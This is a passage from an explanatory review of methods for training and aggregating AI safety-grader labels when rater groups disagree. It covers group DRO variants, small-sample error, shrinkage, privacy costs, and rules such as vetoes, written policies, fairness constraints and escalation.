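Another safeguard is to limit how far the group weights can move. Jian and Yang (2026) do this for preference data in *TPO*. The weights can differ from the groups' shares of the training data by a total variation distance of at most ρ, which the developer sets. At ρ = 0, the group part of the method reduces to average-loss training, and a large enough ρ gives group DRO. In the two-group example, a limit of 0.1 lets B's weight rise from 0.2 to 0.3, which moves the score on output 3 to 0.45. The worst-group loss falls from 0.32 to 0.28, and the average loss barely rises, from 0.240 to 0.2425. This achieves more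 than half of group DRO's improvement for B with a quarter of its increase in average loss, so a developer may not need the full worst-group solution.

TPO also prepares the model for changes within groups. It trains on slightly altered representations of the prompts and allows for the possibility that some preferences are noisy or will change after training. This could help safety graders, since users' prompts often differ from those that raters saw.

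Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, object that a strict worst-group objective ignores other groups that are served almost as badly. They rank the groups by accuracy after each round of training and give extra weight to several of the worst. If r is a group's rank, counting the worst group as 0, and C is now the rank at which the extra weight ends, the weight is

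log₂(C + 2) / log₂(r + 2)

When C is 6, the worst group has a weight of 3, the third worst 1.5 and the seventh worst 1. The objection applies less to the group DRO algorithm than to its objective, because the algorithm also gives some weight to other groups during training, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

The groups in their experiments are closer to rater groups than the groups in the bird and celebrity experiments. Each group is one person's reviews on Amazon, IMDb or Yelp, and the model predicts the star rating that person gave. For Amazon reviewers who were not in the training data, a model with ordinary training was right 71.9% of the time on average, but only 12.0% of the time for the worst-served reviewer. Liu and colleagues report that their ranking method outperformed several existing ones. However, each reviewer rated only their own text, so the model may fail because a person's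 writing or use of the stars is unusual. Safety datasets in which everyone rates the same outputs would separate these two causes.

The amount of data from the smallest group limits all these methods. For a simplified class of models, Jian and Yang prove that the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as the inverse fourth root of the smallest group's sample size. To halve this bound on the error, a developer would need about 16 times as many comparisons from that group.

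## What can be done when rater groups are unknown, small or overlapping?

Worst-group training requires a developer to know each rater's group and to have enough raters in each group to estimate its loss. Many safety datasets meet neither requirement. If a group is small, training may fit the habits of its few members who took part. If nobody recorded the groups, a developer can still look for ratings that the grader predicts badly, but these will include careless ratings as well as sincere minority judgements.

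### Sampling error in small groups

If a share q of a group would call an output unsafe and n members rate it, the standard error of the recorded share is

√( q(1 − q) / n )

If half of a group would object to an output, the share of sampled raters who object typically differs from the true share by about 19 percentage points with 7 raters and 6 with 75. In the DICES-350 analysis by Omar and colleagues, the smallest group was the 7 raters whose education was listed as "other", and the largest was the 75 with a college degree. With seven raters, the recorded share will be below 30% or above 70% about 45% of the time.

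Averaging over many outputs cannot remove all the error in a group's average loss, because the same seven people rate them all. Suppose each rater's loss is the percentage of outputs on which they disagree with the grader, and this percentage has a standard deviation of 10 points among the members of a group. The standard error of the group's average loss is then at least 3.8 points with seven raters and 1.2 points with 75, however many outputs they rate.

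Worst-group loss is especially sensitive to these errors, because taking the maximum selects the group with the most unlucky estimate. If K independent groups have the same true loss L and the same standard error s, the highest recorded loss will on average be

L + e_K · s

where e_K is about 0.56 for two groups, 1.54 for ten and 1.67 for 13. With 13 groups of 16 raters each and a true loss of 30% in every group, the worst group would appear to have a loss of about 34%. With seven raters per group, it would appear to be about 36%.

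When groups differ in size, the smallest is the most likely to look worst. If all 13 groups in DICES-350 had the same true loss, the smallest, with seven raters, would have the highest recorded loss about 23% of the time, compared with the 8% expected if each group had an equal chance. This calculation treats the groups as independent, although they actually overlap.

Group DRO would raise the weight of such a group at every step, and because training reuses the same ratings, nothing would correct the mistake. The grader would learn the leanings of those seven people and might fit other members of their group no better than before. Sagawa and colleagues' size adjustment adds more to the loss of smaller groups, so it would increase the seven raters' weight further.

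A developer can remove the bias from the reported figure by splitting each group's raters in half, using one half to find the worst group and the other to measure its loss. But in a group of seven, this leaves only three or four people to measure the loss, so the estimate would be very imprecise.

### Shrinkage and minimum group sizes

Multilevel shrinkage moves each group's estimate towards the average for all groups, and moves it furthest when the group has little data:

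shrunken loss = λ_g · (recorded loss of g) + (1 − λ_g) · (average loss)

λ_g = τ² / (τ² + s_g²)

Here s_g is the standard error for group g, and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true losses. Suppose the average loss is 30%, τ is 3 points, and two groups both have a recorded loss of 40%. With the standard errors above, λ_g is 0.39 for a group of seven and 0.87 for a group of 75. Their shrunken losses are about 34% and 39%, so worst-group training would start with the larger group.

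For a single output, a developer can shrink a group's share of unsafe ratings towards the pooled share in the same way. If six of a group's seven members call an output unsafe, the recorded share is 86%. With a pooled share of 40% and group shares that typically differ from it by 10 points, the shrunken estimate is about 50%.

Shrinkage reduces the error for a typical group, but it can hide a small group that the grader serves badly, because it gives less weight to a group's ratings when few of its members were in the pool. The value of τ also has to be estimated from the data, and the estimate will be poor when there are only a few groups. Developers should therefore report the recorded loss and its standard error beside the shrunken figure, and recruit more raters from any group whose recorded loss is high but uncertain.

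Setting a minimum group size is simpler. A developer needs 25 raters from a group to get a standard error of at most 0.10 on a single output, and 100 raters for 0.05. Leaving smaller groups out of the maximum keeps training from fitting the noise in their ratings, but it also removes them from the objective. The minimum works better as a recruitment target, as in the balanced recruitment for the DIVE image dataset.

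Some published minimums for the number of outputs or ratings are only enough to make a calculation possible. The group-wise version of the AltRA-Test needs about 100 outputs, with three ratings per output from each group. In simulations with 100 outputs, the ordinary test accepted 88% of the graders that were better than the human raters. But the test repeatedly draws new sets of outputs and ratings from the same people, so in data like DICES-350 it doesn't measure how much the result depends on which members of the group took part.

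### Overlapping groups

Every rater belongs to several groups at once, and combining attributes soon leaves few raters in each combination. Aroyo and colleagues planned DICES-350 around 12 combinations of age and ethnicity with ten raters each, which gives a standard error of 0.16 when those raters split evenly on an output. Dividing each combination by two genders would leave five raters in each and raise the standard error to 0.22. The age, education, gender and race categories that Omar and colleagues used have 90 possible combinations, with an average of 1.4 raters in each.

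A multilevel model can reduce this problem by estimating the separate effects of, for example, race and gender, and shrinking any extra effect of their combination towards zero. The estimate for White women then draws on data from all White raters and all women. But shrinking these extra effects too strongly can hide real differences, such as the opposite patterns of White men and White women in the GRASP analysis.

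Dividing people into every combination of K groups could create 2^K separate problems. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this by using each participant's choice for every group that person belongs to. The number of participants their guarantee requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. Adding more large groups therefore requires few additional participants, but protecting a group that makes up 2% of the population takes roughly ten times as many participants as protecting one that makes up 20%.

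Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee also needs fewer participants if one of the two answers shown is one the system would currently give, instead of both being random. With six possible answers, this reduces the required number by about two thirds. The guarantee does not extend to a grader that gives one verdict for everyone, but collecting safety ratings mainly on outputs near the grader's cut-off might similarly save effort.

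### Training without group labels

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to protect groups without knowing who belongs to them. A developer only has to choose α, the smallest share of the data that a group might make up. Training then minimises the loss under the worst weighting of the individual examples, where the weights u_i average 1 and the mean of (u_i − 1)² is at most (1/α − 1)². This covers any group with a share of at least α, because the loss under the worst weighting is at least as high as the loss with all the weight on that group.

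In practice, the researchers choose a threshold η and minimise the average of

max(ℓ − η, 0)²

where ℓ is the loss on one example. Examples with a loss below η have no influence, and the influence of the others grows with their distance above it. If η is 0.5, an example with a loss of 1.5 has five times the influence of one with a loss of 0.7. A search over η finds the value that corresponds to the chosen α.

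The researchers tested this on a system that suggests the next word as people type. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets in African American and Standard American English, and had 1,000 crowd workers retype tweets using the models' suggestions. They then used the workers' answers to simulate a service that loses dissatisfied users and retrains on those who stay. Compared with average-loss training, the method raised median satisfaction in the minority group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would continue using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. The majority's results fell slightly. The groups in this experiment used different words, so the model could improve for one without contradicting the other.

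Safety ratings are a harder case. In the worked example, one rater in ten dissents on each of outputs 1 and 2, so 20 of the 300 ratings are dissents. If α is set to 0.2 to match the size of group B, the permitted weightings include one that puts all the weight on those 20 ratings. With squared error, the best response is to score all three outputs 0.50. Group DRO would give that score only to output 3, where the groups differ.

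Hashimoto and colleagues' guarantee is tightest when losses vary much more between groups than within them. In DICES, most disagreement is within groups, so the method would mainly protect dissenters scattered across groups. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that noisy or malicious examples can resemble a minority group, and they leave open whether an algorithm can be both robust to such examples and fair to unknown groups.

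*Just Train Twice* (2021) takes a simpler approach. It trains one model in the ordinary way, with regularisation, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Group labels are useful for choosing the settings, but they are needed only for a small validation set.

If the first model learned the majority labels in the worked example, it would get 60 of the 300 individual ratings wrong. Forty of these come from A and 20 from B, so most of the extra weight would go to A, which the model already served better. Giving the 60 ratings more than 1.5 times the weight of the others would still change the verdict on output 3 to "unsafe", as B's raters want. Giving them more than nine times the weight would also reverse the verdicts on outputs 1 and 2, which 90% of each group support. The method needs individual ratings because a majority vote would remove B's objections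 from the data.

In the approach of *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), a second model learns which examples deserve more weight. The two models have opposite aims:

min_f max_v Σ v(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

Training adjusts the grader f to reduce the weighted loss and the adversary v to increase it by moving weight to the examples that the grader predicts worst. The adversary calculates each weight from the example's features and label, so a simple enough adversary has to find a pattern and cannot easily pick out isolated errors. For a safety grader, it might find that "unsafe" ratings of medical advice have a high loss. If its inputs include nothing about the raters, it can identify only kinds of outputs and ratings, so a group whose ratings differ on many unrelated topics would be hard to find.

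Later work gives reasons to try simpler methods first. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites evidence that ordinary training can also improve results for the worst group if developers balance the classes by sampling them equally often or discarding examples from the larger ones. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trained most of a network on one part of the data and retrained its final layer on another. This method performed consistently well against both group DRO and *Just Train Twice* on image and text benchmarks, including when only the validation examples had group labels. These benchmarks have correct labels, so the comparisons do not show which method would work best when raters sincerely disagree.

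A developer who knows which ratings came from the same person can avoid some of these problems by treating each rater as a group, as Liu and colleagues did with reviewers. A rater who dissents on one output in ten would then have a low average loss, while a rater the grader regularly contradicts would have a high one. This method needs no demographic data, but it makes careless raters look like the worst-served groups.

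### Using disagreement as the group

A developer without group labels could also sort outputs by how much their raters disagree, and give the most contested ones more weight. The usual measure is entropy:

H(x) = −q(x) · log₂ q(x) − (1 − q(x)) · log₂(1 − q(x))

Entropy is 0 when all raters agree and 1 when they split evenly. It is 0.47 for outputs 1 and 2 and 0.97 for output 3. The developer could divide the outputs into low, medium and high entropy bins, then either give the high bin a higher fixed weight or use the bins as the groups in group DRO.

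With cross-entropy loss, the second option needs a correction. The lowest possible loss on an output equals the output's entropy, so group DRO would keep increasing the weight of the high-entropy bin even if the grader predicted every share perfectly. Subtracting the entropy from the loss avoids this and gives the excess loss described in the previous section.

Even with this correction, the method does not favour any group of raters. Raising the weight of output 3 increases the penalty for not matching its ratings, but the score with the lowest loss is still 0.40, so group B's ratings count for no more than before.

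Entropy can also be a poor measure of disagreement between groups. If everyone in a group that makes up 5% of the pool calls an output unsafe and everyone else calls it safe, the entropy is only 0.29, whereas an output that divides every group evenly has an entropy of 1. The bins would therefore give more weight to disagreement within groups than to a small group's unanimous objection.

With few raters per output, high-entropy bins also collect rating errors. Suppose that 90% of outputs have a clear answer, which each rater gets wrong 10% of the time, and that the other 10% divide people evenly. With three raters per output, 27% of the clear outputs and 75% of the contested ones will have a split vote. About three quarters of the outputs in the high-entropy bin would then be clear cases with a mistaken rating, and raising the bin's weight would train the grader harder on those mistakes. More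 raters would help separate the clear outputs from the contested ones, but would not show whether the remaining disagreement follows group lines. Omar and colleagues similarly say that choosing panels with diverse labels cannot replace group information, because diversity alone doesn't distinguish a minority view from noise.

Research on noisy labels recommends the opposite. In *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo, Yi and Wang (2024) assume that every item has one true label. They estimate the probability of each possible label from the raters' answers, and allow for errors in that estimate by minimising the worst-case loss over a range of similar probabilities. Their algorithm then labels an item only when one answer is sufficiently more probable than the others, and filters out uncertain items.

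Suppose that three raters are each right 80% of the time and that both labels are equally common. A unanimous vote makes the chosen label 64 times as probable as the other, while a two-to-one vote makes it only four times as probable. If the developer requires a ratio of ten, the filter keeps the unanimous outputs and drops the split ones. Dropping them is sensible if the minority rating is a mistake, but if it comes from a group with a different standard, the filter removes the outputs that contain the most information about that group.

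Entropy weighting and filtering thus make opposite assumptions about a split vote. A developer can test them by checking whether the same people dissent repeatedly. Suppose the 100 raters in the worked example judge ten outputs like output 3. If every rater had an independent 40% chance of objecting to each output, only about one would object to eight or more. If the chance were instead 30% for each rater in A and 80% for each rater in B, about 14 would, nearly all of them from B. Repeated dissent can also come from misunderstanding the task, as Oesterling and colleagues found for some DICES raters, so the developer should ask repeat dissenters for their reasons before changing their weight.

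### Separating the outputs from the raters

Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that entropy weighting mixes together. One is about which inputs a model will receive, and the other is about how people will label them. They describe several possible "environments", each with its own mix of inputs, and several "labelers", each with their own way of judging. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that a developer considers plausible. Here it contains every pairing of an environment i with a labeller j, and all mixtures of the pairings. Robust training solves

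min_f max_{i, j} L_ij(f)

where L_ij is the average loss when labeller j judges the inputs from environment i. The worst case over all mixtures always occurs at one of the original pairings, so the developer only has to compare a finite list. If there is one environment and the labellers are rater groups, this is the same objective as group DRO.

In these terms, giving contested outputs more weight changes the environment but not the labeller. It prepares the grader for use where contested outputs are more common, but does not protect any particular group's judgement.

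Venkatesh and colleagues also show how a change in the inputs can expose existing disagreement. In the worked example, the shares of A and B that call an output unsafe differ by 50 points on output 3 and not at all on the others, so the average difference is about 17 points. If 60% of the outputs in actual use were like output 3, the average difference would be 30 points, even though no rater had changed their mind. A developer should therefore check for group differences on the kinds of outputs the grader will receive, as well as on the test set.

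When the environment is fixed, the size of the credal set equals the highest disagreement rate between any two labellers, which the developer can measure directly. But if each labeller is a single rater, someone who answers at random will disagree with everyone else about half the time and may determine the result. The maximum over many pairs is also biased upward, as described earlier. Treating groups as labellers reduces both problems but requires group labels, which may be missing.

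### Reward functions that split as raters do

Rather than change the weights of the ratings, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement with several reward functions, each of which ranks outputs consistently. Reward function r_j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. For outputs a and b to the same prompt, the set of functions predicts that the share of raters who prefer a is

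p̂ = Σ_j α_j · 1[ r_j(a) > r_j(b) ]

The bracket equals 1 if function j prefers a and 0 otherwise. The set is pairwise calibrated if p̂ matches the actual share on every pair. The error is the average squared difference between p̂ and the actual share.

A small set of reward models can be enough to approximate how raters split. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly drawn raters and weight them equally, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), or 0.01 with 25 raters. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known shares. They therefore add reward models one at a time. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response a to response b, and the first model also prefers a. The predicted share for a is 1 and the remaining error is −0.4, so training pushes the second model to prefer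 b. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then reproduce the split. The method readjusts all the weights after adding each model.

The researchers trained eight models on each of four preference datasets, three with human raters and one with simulated preferences. Two to four models matched the split among raters more closely than any single reward function that always picks one side, and the improvement levelled off at about six. Beating such a function is a weak standard for a safety grader, because one model trained on soft labels can also predict that 60% of raters will choose one side. The advantage of using several models is that each offers a consistent alternative view.

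Those views need not belong to any real group. If 40% of raters dissent on each of two pairs, the same 40% may have dissented both times, or two separate groups of 40% may have dissented once each. The shares are the same in both cases, so a developer cannot tell them apart without raters' identities. Halpern and colleagues accept this limitation and look for any set of functions that matches the shares. MaxMin-RLHF tracks which choices came from the same person.

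If raters' group identities are unknown, a developer cannot measure the loss for any group, tell whose views a reward function represents, or deliberately give a group more influence. Applying a worst-case objective to the reward functions might protect a combination of preferences that nobody holds.

Halpern and colleagues give a way to remove extreme functions, which disagree with the population much more than the best single function does, and prove a limit on how much this can worsen calibration. Removing functions fitted to careless ratings could help, but the method may also remove a function that correctly represents a small group with unusual preferences, because that function may disagree with most people too.

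To use the method for safety grading, a developer would also have to give each reward function its own cut-off, because the functions only rank outputs. They could all rank a mild insult above a threat, but the ranking would not show whether the insult is safe. The cut-offs would be fitted so that the weighted share of "unsafe" verdicts matches the raters' share. Halpern and colleagues suggest that people may agree more about safety than about other preferences, but the DICES ratings show that this cannot be assumed.

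### The privacy cost of group labels

Recording raters' groups solves many of these problems but exposes raters to new risks. Safety ratings can reveal what a person thinks about race, religion or politics. A detailed profile can identify a rater even without a name, as most of the full profiles in Fleisig and colleagues' toxicity data would. Aroyo and colleagues had raters sign a consent form, collected demographics only after the rating task and offered "Prefer not to answer" for every question. These steps let raters choose what to disclose, but they do not stop someone from identifying those who answer.

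A developer could keep the individual records private and publish only each group's average loss, but even an average can reveal a lot about the members of a very small group. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, so that the published result depends very little on any one person. One rater in a group of n can change the group's average loss by at most 1/n. With a privacy parameter of 1, a common choice, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/n, which is 20 percentage points for a group of seven and 2 points for a group of 75. The noise therefore makes estimates least useful for the smallest groups, which already have the largest sampling errors. Publishing more results would require more noise.

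Developers can also collect less demographic information. *Just Train Twice* and Nguyen's method need group labels only for validation, so a developer could ask a separate validation panel about their backgrounds and leave the training raters anonymous. Developers could instead ask about raters' online experiences, as Fleisig and colleagues did, although a question about experiencing toxic content can be sensitive too. A validation panel still needs enough people from each group who are willing to answer. If members of one group are more likely to choose "Prefer not to answer", the loss recorded for that group will cover only those who disclosed their background.

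## How should conflicting group judgements become one verdict?

Even if a grader correctly predicts that 30% of one group and 80% of another would object to an output, it must label that output "safe" or "unsafe". The developer needs a rule for turning group judgements into a verdict, whether to create training labels or to combine the grader's predictions in use. The main options are to follow the pooled majority, give every group equal weight, protect the worst-served group, let any group veto an output, give priority to the people an output targets, or have trained raters apply a written policy.

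### Four rules applied to output 3

The first four rules need only the ratings from the worked example, where A supplied 80 raters and B supplied 20.

| Rule | Calculation for output 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled majority | 40 of 100 raters object | Safe |
| Equal weight per group | The average of 30% and 80% is 55% | Unsafe |
| Protection of the worst-served group | "Safe" contradicts 80% of B, "unsafe" contradicts 70% of A | Unsafe |
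| Veto for any group | Most of B objects | Unsafe |

The last three rules give the same verdict here, but if 60% of B objected instead of 80%, only the veto would label the output unsafe.

The best argument for the pooled majority is that every rater counts equally, so the verdict contradicts as few raters as possible. Calling output 3 "safe" contradicts 40 people, whereas "unsafe" would contradict 60. This matters most if the pool resembles the people the verdict will affect. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, call such a pool diverse in the "representative" sense and point out that choosing the population to match is often a value judgement. The main objection is that a small group with a different standard can be outvoted every time. If a test set contained 50 outputs like output 3, B's majority would be overruled on all 50.

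Equal weighting corresponds to what Fazelpour and De-Arteaga call "egalitarian" diversity. The political argument for it is equal participation, and the practical argument is that a wider range of perspectives makes a panel less likely to accept an unjustified assumption. They also describe an argument against it, which is that equal weights can give unfounded outlier views too much influence when there is strong evidence on a question. Another problem is that the verdict depends on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer split A into two groups with identical views, the average on output 3 would fall from 55% to 47%, and the verdict would change to "safe" even though no one had changed their mind.

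Splitting A doesn't affect the worst-served rule, because "safe" would still contradict 80% of B. The argument for this rule is that small benefits to a large group should not outweigh a serious failure for a small one. But on output 3, the rule contradicts 20 more raters to lower the highest rate of disagreement from 80% to 70%. The result also depends on the loss. With squared error, group DRO scored this output 0.50, a tie.

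A veto makes most sense when a missed violation is much worse than a false alarm. It also lets a group that knows something the others don't, such as a local law, stop an output that everyone else would pass. Oesterling and colleagues, who inferred rules from the DICES ratings, suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to those fitted to the majority label. Since their rules can only produce "unsafe" verdicts, adding them comes close to a veto.

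The cost is false alarms. Suppose that each of 13 groups, the number in the DICES-350 test by Omar and colleagues, wrongly objects to a safe output with probability 0.05. If the groups' errors are independent, the probability that at least one group objects is

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49

Almost half (49%) of the safe outputs would therefore fail. To keep that share at 5%, each group could wrongly object to only about 0.4% of safe outputs. Fewer than 49% would fail if the groups tended to make the same mistakes, as overlapping groups probably would.

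Small groups would cause most of the false vetoes. If each member has a 30% chance of objecting, a majority will object about 13% of the time in a group of seven and almost never in a group of 75. A developer could require a larger majority and a minimum number of raters before a veto counts, or use the veto only to send an output for review.

A veto can also harm the people it is meant to protect. A group that considers any mention of same-sex relationships unsafe could block health advice for gay users, who would have no equivalent power to keep it available.

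### Priority for the people an output targets

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga draw on standpoint theory, a tradition in feminist philosophy which holds that people's social position affects what they can know. Many of its proponents argue that members of marginalised groups can, in some contexts, understand an institution or practice better than those who benefit from it. In the case of hate speech, the argument is that the majority may not notice that a common expression is demeaning, while the people it demeans recognise it at once. On this view, their ratings of such outputs should count for more because they are more likely to be right.

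Gupta and colleagues add that a targeted group may have more at stake. They cite evidence that raters with negative beliefs about a group are less likely to label speech against it as hateful, which is a reason to give those raters less influence on such outputs. A developer could prioritise the targeted group through the weights in Gupta and colleagues' SAJ-MTL model or the composition of a jury.

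The arguments from knowledge and from stakes can lead to different policies. If targeted raters recognise a coded insult that others miss, explaining it to the others may end the disagreement, and then the argument from knowledge no longer supports giving any group priority. The argument from stakes still applies when everyone has the same information, because an insult harms its targets more than it harms bystanders.

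The main objection is that the rule treats a group as if it had one view. In the DICES conversation about the lynching tree, 7 of the 23 Black raters did not call the chatbot's reply unsafe, and a rule that followed the majority of Black raters would overrule them on behalf of their own group. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga anticipate this problem by distinguishing a standpoint from the perspective a person has simply by belonging to a demographic group. In their account, group membership makes a standpoint more likely, but people reach it by engaging with the relevant issues. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also say that researchers must test for the advantage in each context.

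This weakens the case for using a demographic label as a proxy for expertise. A developer who relies on the argument from knowledge should look for raters with relevant experience and check whether they identify harms that others later acknowledge. The argument from stakes fits demographic weights better, but it leaves open which members should speak for the group. Keeping the spread of ratings within the group at least shows when members disagree.

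Developers also shouldn't give priority to whichever group flags the most outputs. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) cautions that the people harmed by images should help identify and reduce those harms, whether or not they appear especially sensitive in a rating task. Members of a targeted group may be more permissive than others, for example about a joke that uses a reclaimed insult. If their judgements had priority, their acceptance would count too, whereas a veto would count only their objections.

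Whether the groups' ratings conflict depends on what raters were asked. Wang and colleagues, who compared harm to oneself with harm to others in the DIVE image ratings, note that safety tasks usually leave raters to assume whose safety is at issue. If raters on output 3 reported whether it harmed them personally, A's 30% and B's 80% could both be accurate, and the developer would have to decide how much harm to accept. If they reported whether it would harm people in B, the two groups would disagree about the same thing, and B's members would probably be better placed to judge.

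### Applying a written policy

Another view is that when a company has a safety policy, the grader should judge whether an output breaks it rather than combine raters' opinions. Users can read a published policy and object to it, which is much harder to do with the average opinion of an anonymous panel.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this approach prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation, by contrast, asks raters for their own judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech but received different instructions:

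| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ measures agreement among many raters, corrected for chance. The detailed guidelines produced the agreement. Telling people to apply criteria made no difference by itself, and raters given only a short definition tended to disagree about the same posts as raters giving their personal views. These results are good evidence that a policy can make raters consistent, but they do not show that the policy sets the right threshold or suits different groups equally well.

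The reply to the rules argument is that someone has to interpret the rules. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A response could reasonably be judged on its accuracy, on whether it refers the user to an expert, and on whether it reduces anxiety, but the best response depends on how these principles are ranked. The researchers found that raters in two safety-training datasets had a great deal of this latitude and often used it arbitrarily. Three commercial language models also made significantly different choices from people. A prompted grader may therefore resolve conflicts in a policy differently from the people who wrote it.

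In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that adding more principles can't fully close this gap, because someone must still decide which ones matter in each case. A label of "safe" or "unsafe" does not record that decision. Razeghi compares the problem with the law, where judges also have discretion but must give reasons that others can review. Buyl and colleagues point out that legal precedents develop case by case, which leaves time for correction, whereas a deployed AI system can repeat the same choice across millions of interactions.

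Clarifying the policy can also mean siding with one group. Oesterling and colleagues observe that ambiguous wording is often hard to distinguish from conflicting values. If a developer amended the policy to permit outputs like output 3, raters might agree much more about whether it broke the policy, but only because the developer had adopted the view of A's majority.

A detailed policy is still the best option for cases it clearly covers, since it makes verdicts consistent and shows users whose decision to challenge. The developer still has to decide whose views shape the policy and what happens in cases it doesn't cover. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group of raters even when guidelines discourage personal judgement, because raters will fall back on it wherever the guidelines have gaps. The policy-trained raters in DIVE missed a larger share of biased images than of violent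 or explicit ones, which is a reason to check what a policy leaves out.

One check is to ask raters separately whether an output breaks the policy and whether they consider it unsafe. If 80% of B called output 3 unsafe but only 30% said it broke the policy, they would be disagreeing with the policy itself. If 80% of B but only 30% of A said it broke the policy, the policy's wording would need attention first.

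### Equal flag rates

Some researchers add a fairness condition to the process that combines the ratings. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, require that two kinds of item receive the positive label at nearly the same rate:

| P(flagged | a = 1) − P(flagged | a = 0) | ≤ ε

Here a describes the item, not the rater. In their set of online comments, for example, a is 1 if a comment mentions a group that faces discrimination. The condition therefore concerns fairness to target groups, so a grader could satisfy it perfectly and still match the same rater group's judgement whenever the rater groups disagree.

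The researchers were partly responding to the fact that majority voting can amplify a bias that raters share. Suppose each of five raters independently flags 40% of comments that mention a group and 30% of other comments. The majority will flag about 32% of the first kind and 16% of the second, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to about 15. In their simulation with mostly competent raters, majority voting amplified bias when there were fewer than about 15 raters.

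Their method, FairCrowd, starts with an estimate of the probability p that an item truly deserves the flag. Without a fairness condition, it would flag items for which p is above one half. To meet the condition, it moves the cut-offs in opposite directions:

- flag an item with a = 1 if p > 1/2 + β / (2π₁)
- flag an item with a = 0 if p > 1/2 − β / (2π₀)

Here π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the two kinds of item, and β is the adjustment needed to meet the limit. If 20% of comments mention the group and β is 0.1, the cut-offs are 0.75 for those comments and about 0.44 for the rest. Items exactly at a cut-off may get a random verdict. Singer and colleagues prove that this method makes the fewest errors possible within the limit if the probabilities are correct. If the probabilities are poor, it still meets the limit but makes more errors.

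The guarantee is useful when the two kinds of item should have the same flag rate, but safety violations may be more common among outputs about some groups than others. Suppose a test has 1,000 outputs about a frequently insulted minority, of which 100 are unsafe, and 1,000 other outputs, of which 20 are unsafe. A perfect grader would flag 10% of the first set and 2% of the second. To reduce this gap to one percentage point, the developer would have to make the grader misjudge at least 70 outputs, by passing unsafe ones, flagging harmless ones or both.

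A gap in flag rates isn't proof of bias. Singer and colleagues show that a gap can appear even when a rater treats identical content identically, because the two sets of items may differ in content. A better test of a safety grader would compare flag rates on matched outputs, such as the same sentence with different groups named in it, or compare missed violations and false alarms separately. But measuring those error rates requires a reference label, and someone must still decide whose judgement should supply it.

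### What escalation can resolve

A grader can pass difficult outputs to another model or to a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system in which an inexpensive language model first judges which of two outputs is better. If its confidence is below a cut-off, a stronger model judges the pair, and if no model is confident enough, the system abstains. A developer could then send those cases to human reviewers.

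To estimate confidence, the researchers prompt a model several times, each time with examples of a different person's choices. They average the resulting probabilities, so confidence is low when these simulated raters disagree. They then set the cut-offs with a calibration set of human choices. Starting with a very strict cut-off, they lower it for as long as a statistical upper limit on the rate of disagreement with people stays below a chosen value, α. The guarantee is

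P(verdict = human label | the system gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

The calibration procedure achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ, and the developer also chooses δ. One test used preferences between chatbot answers, with a target of 85% and δ of 0.1. The system gave a verdict on 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

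Where several people rated an item, the guarantee uses their majority label as the human label. If B's majority differs from the pooled majority on 12% of the accepted outputs, a grader that always follows the pooled majority will satisfy the guarantee for any α and still contradict B's majority on that 12%. A developer could calibrate separately for each group, but where two groups' majorities differ on an output, any verdict must contradict one of them. For the system to match each group's majority label at least 90% of the time, these conflicting cases can make up at most 20% of the outputs it accepts.

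The system tends to abstain on contested items. On average, 81.5% of people chose the majority answer for the pairs it left undecided, compared with 90.2% for the pairs it judged. But the model's confidence can also be low because it can't predict what people think, and that needs a different response from disagreement among people.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates them. The method treats the grader's prediction as if it were worth a certain number of human ratings, λ, and combines it with the n ratings already collected:

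estimated share = (λ · predicted share + number who object) / (λ + n)

Suppose a grader predicts that 10% of people will object to output 3, and its prediction counts as much as five ratings. If 4 of 10 people then object, the estimate rises to 30%. If 40 of 100 object, it rises to 39%. More ratings reduce the uncertainty about how many people object, but they don't reduce the disagreement between people, so the estimate settles near 40% instead of moving towards 0 or 100%.

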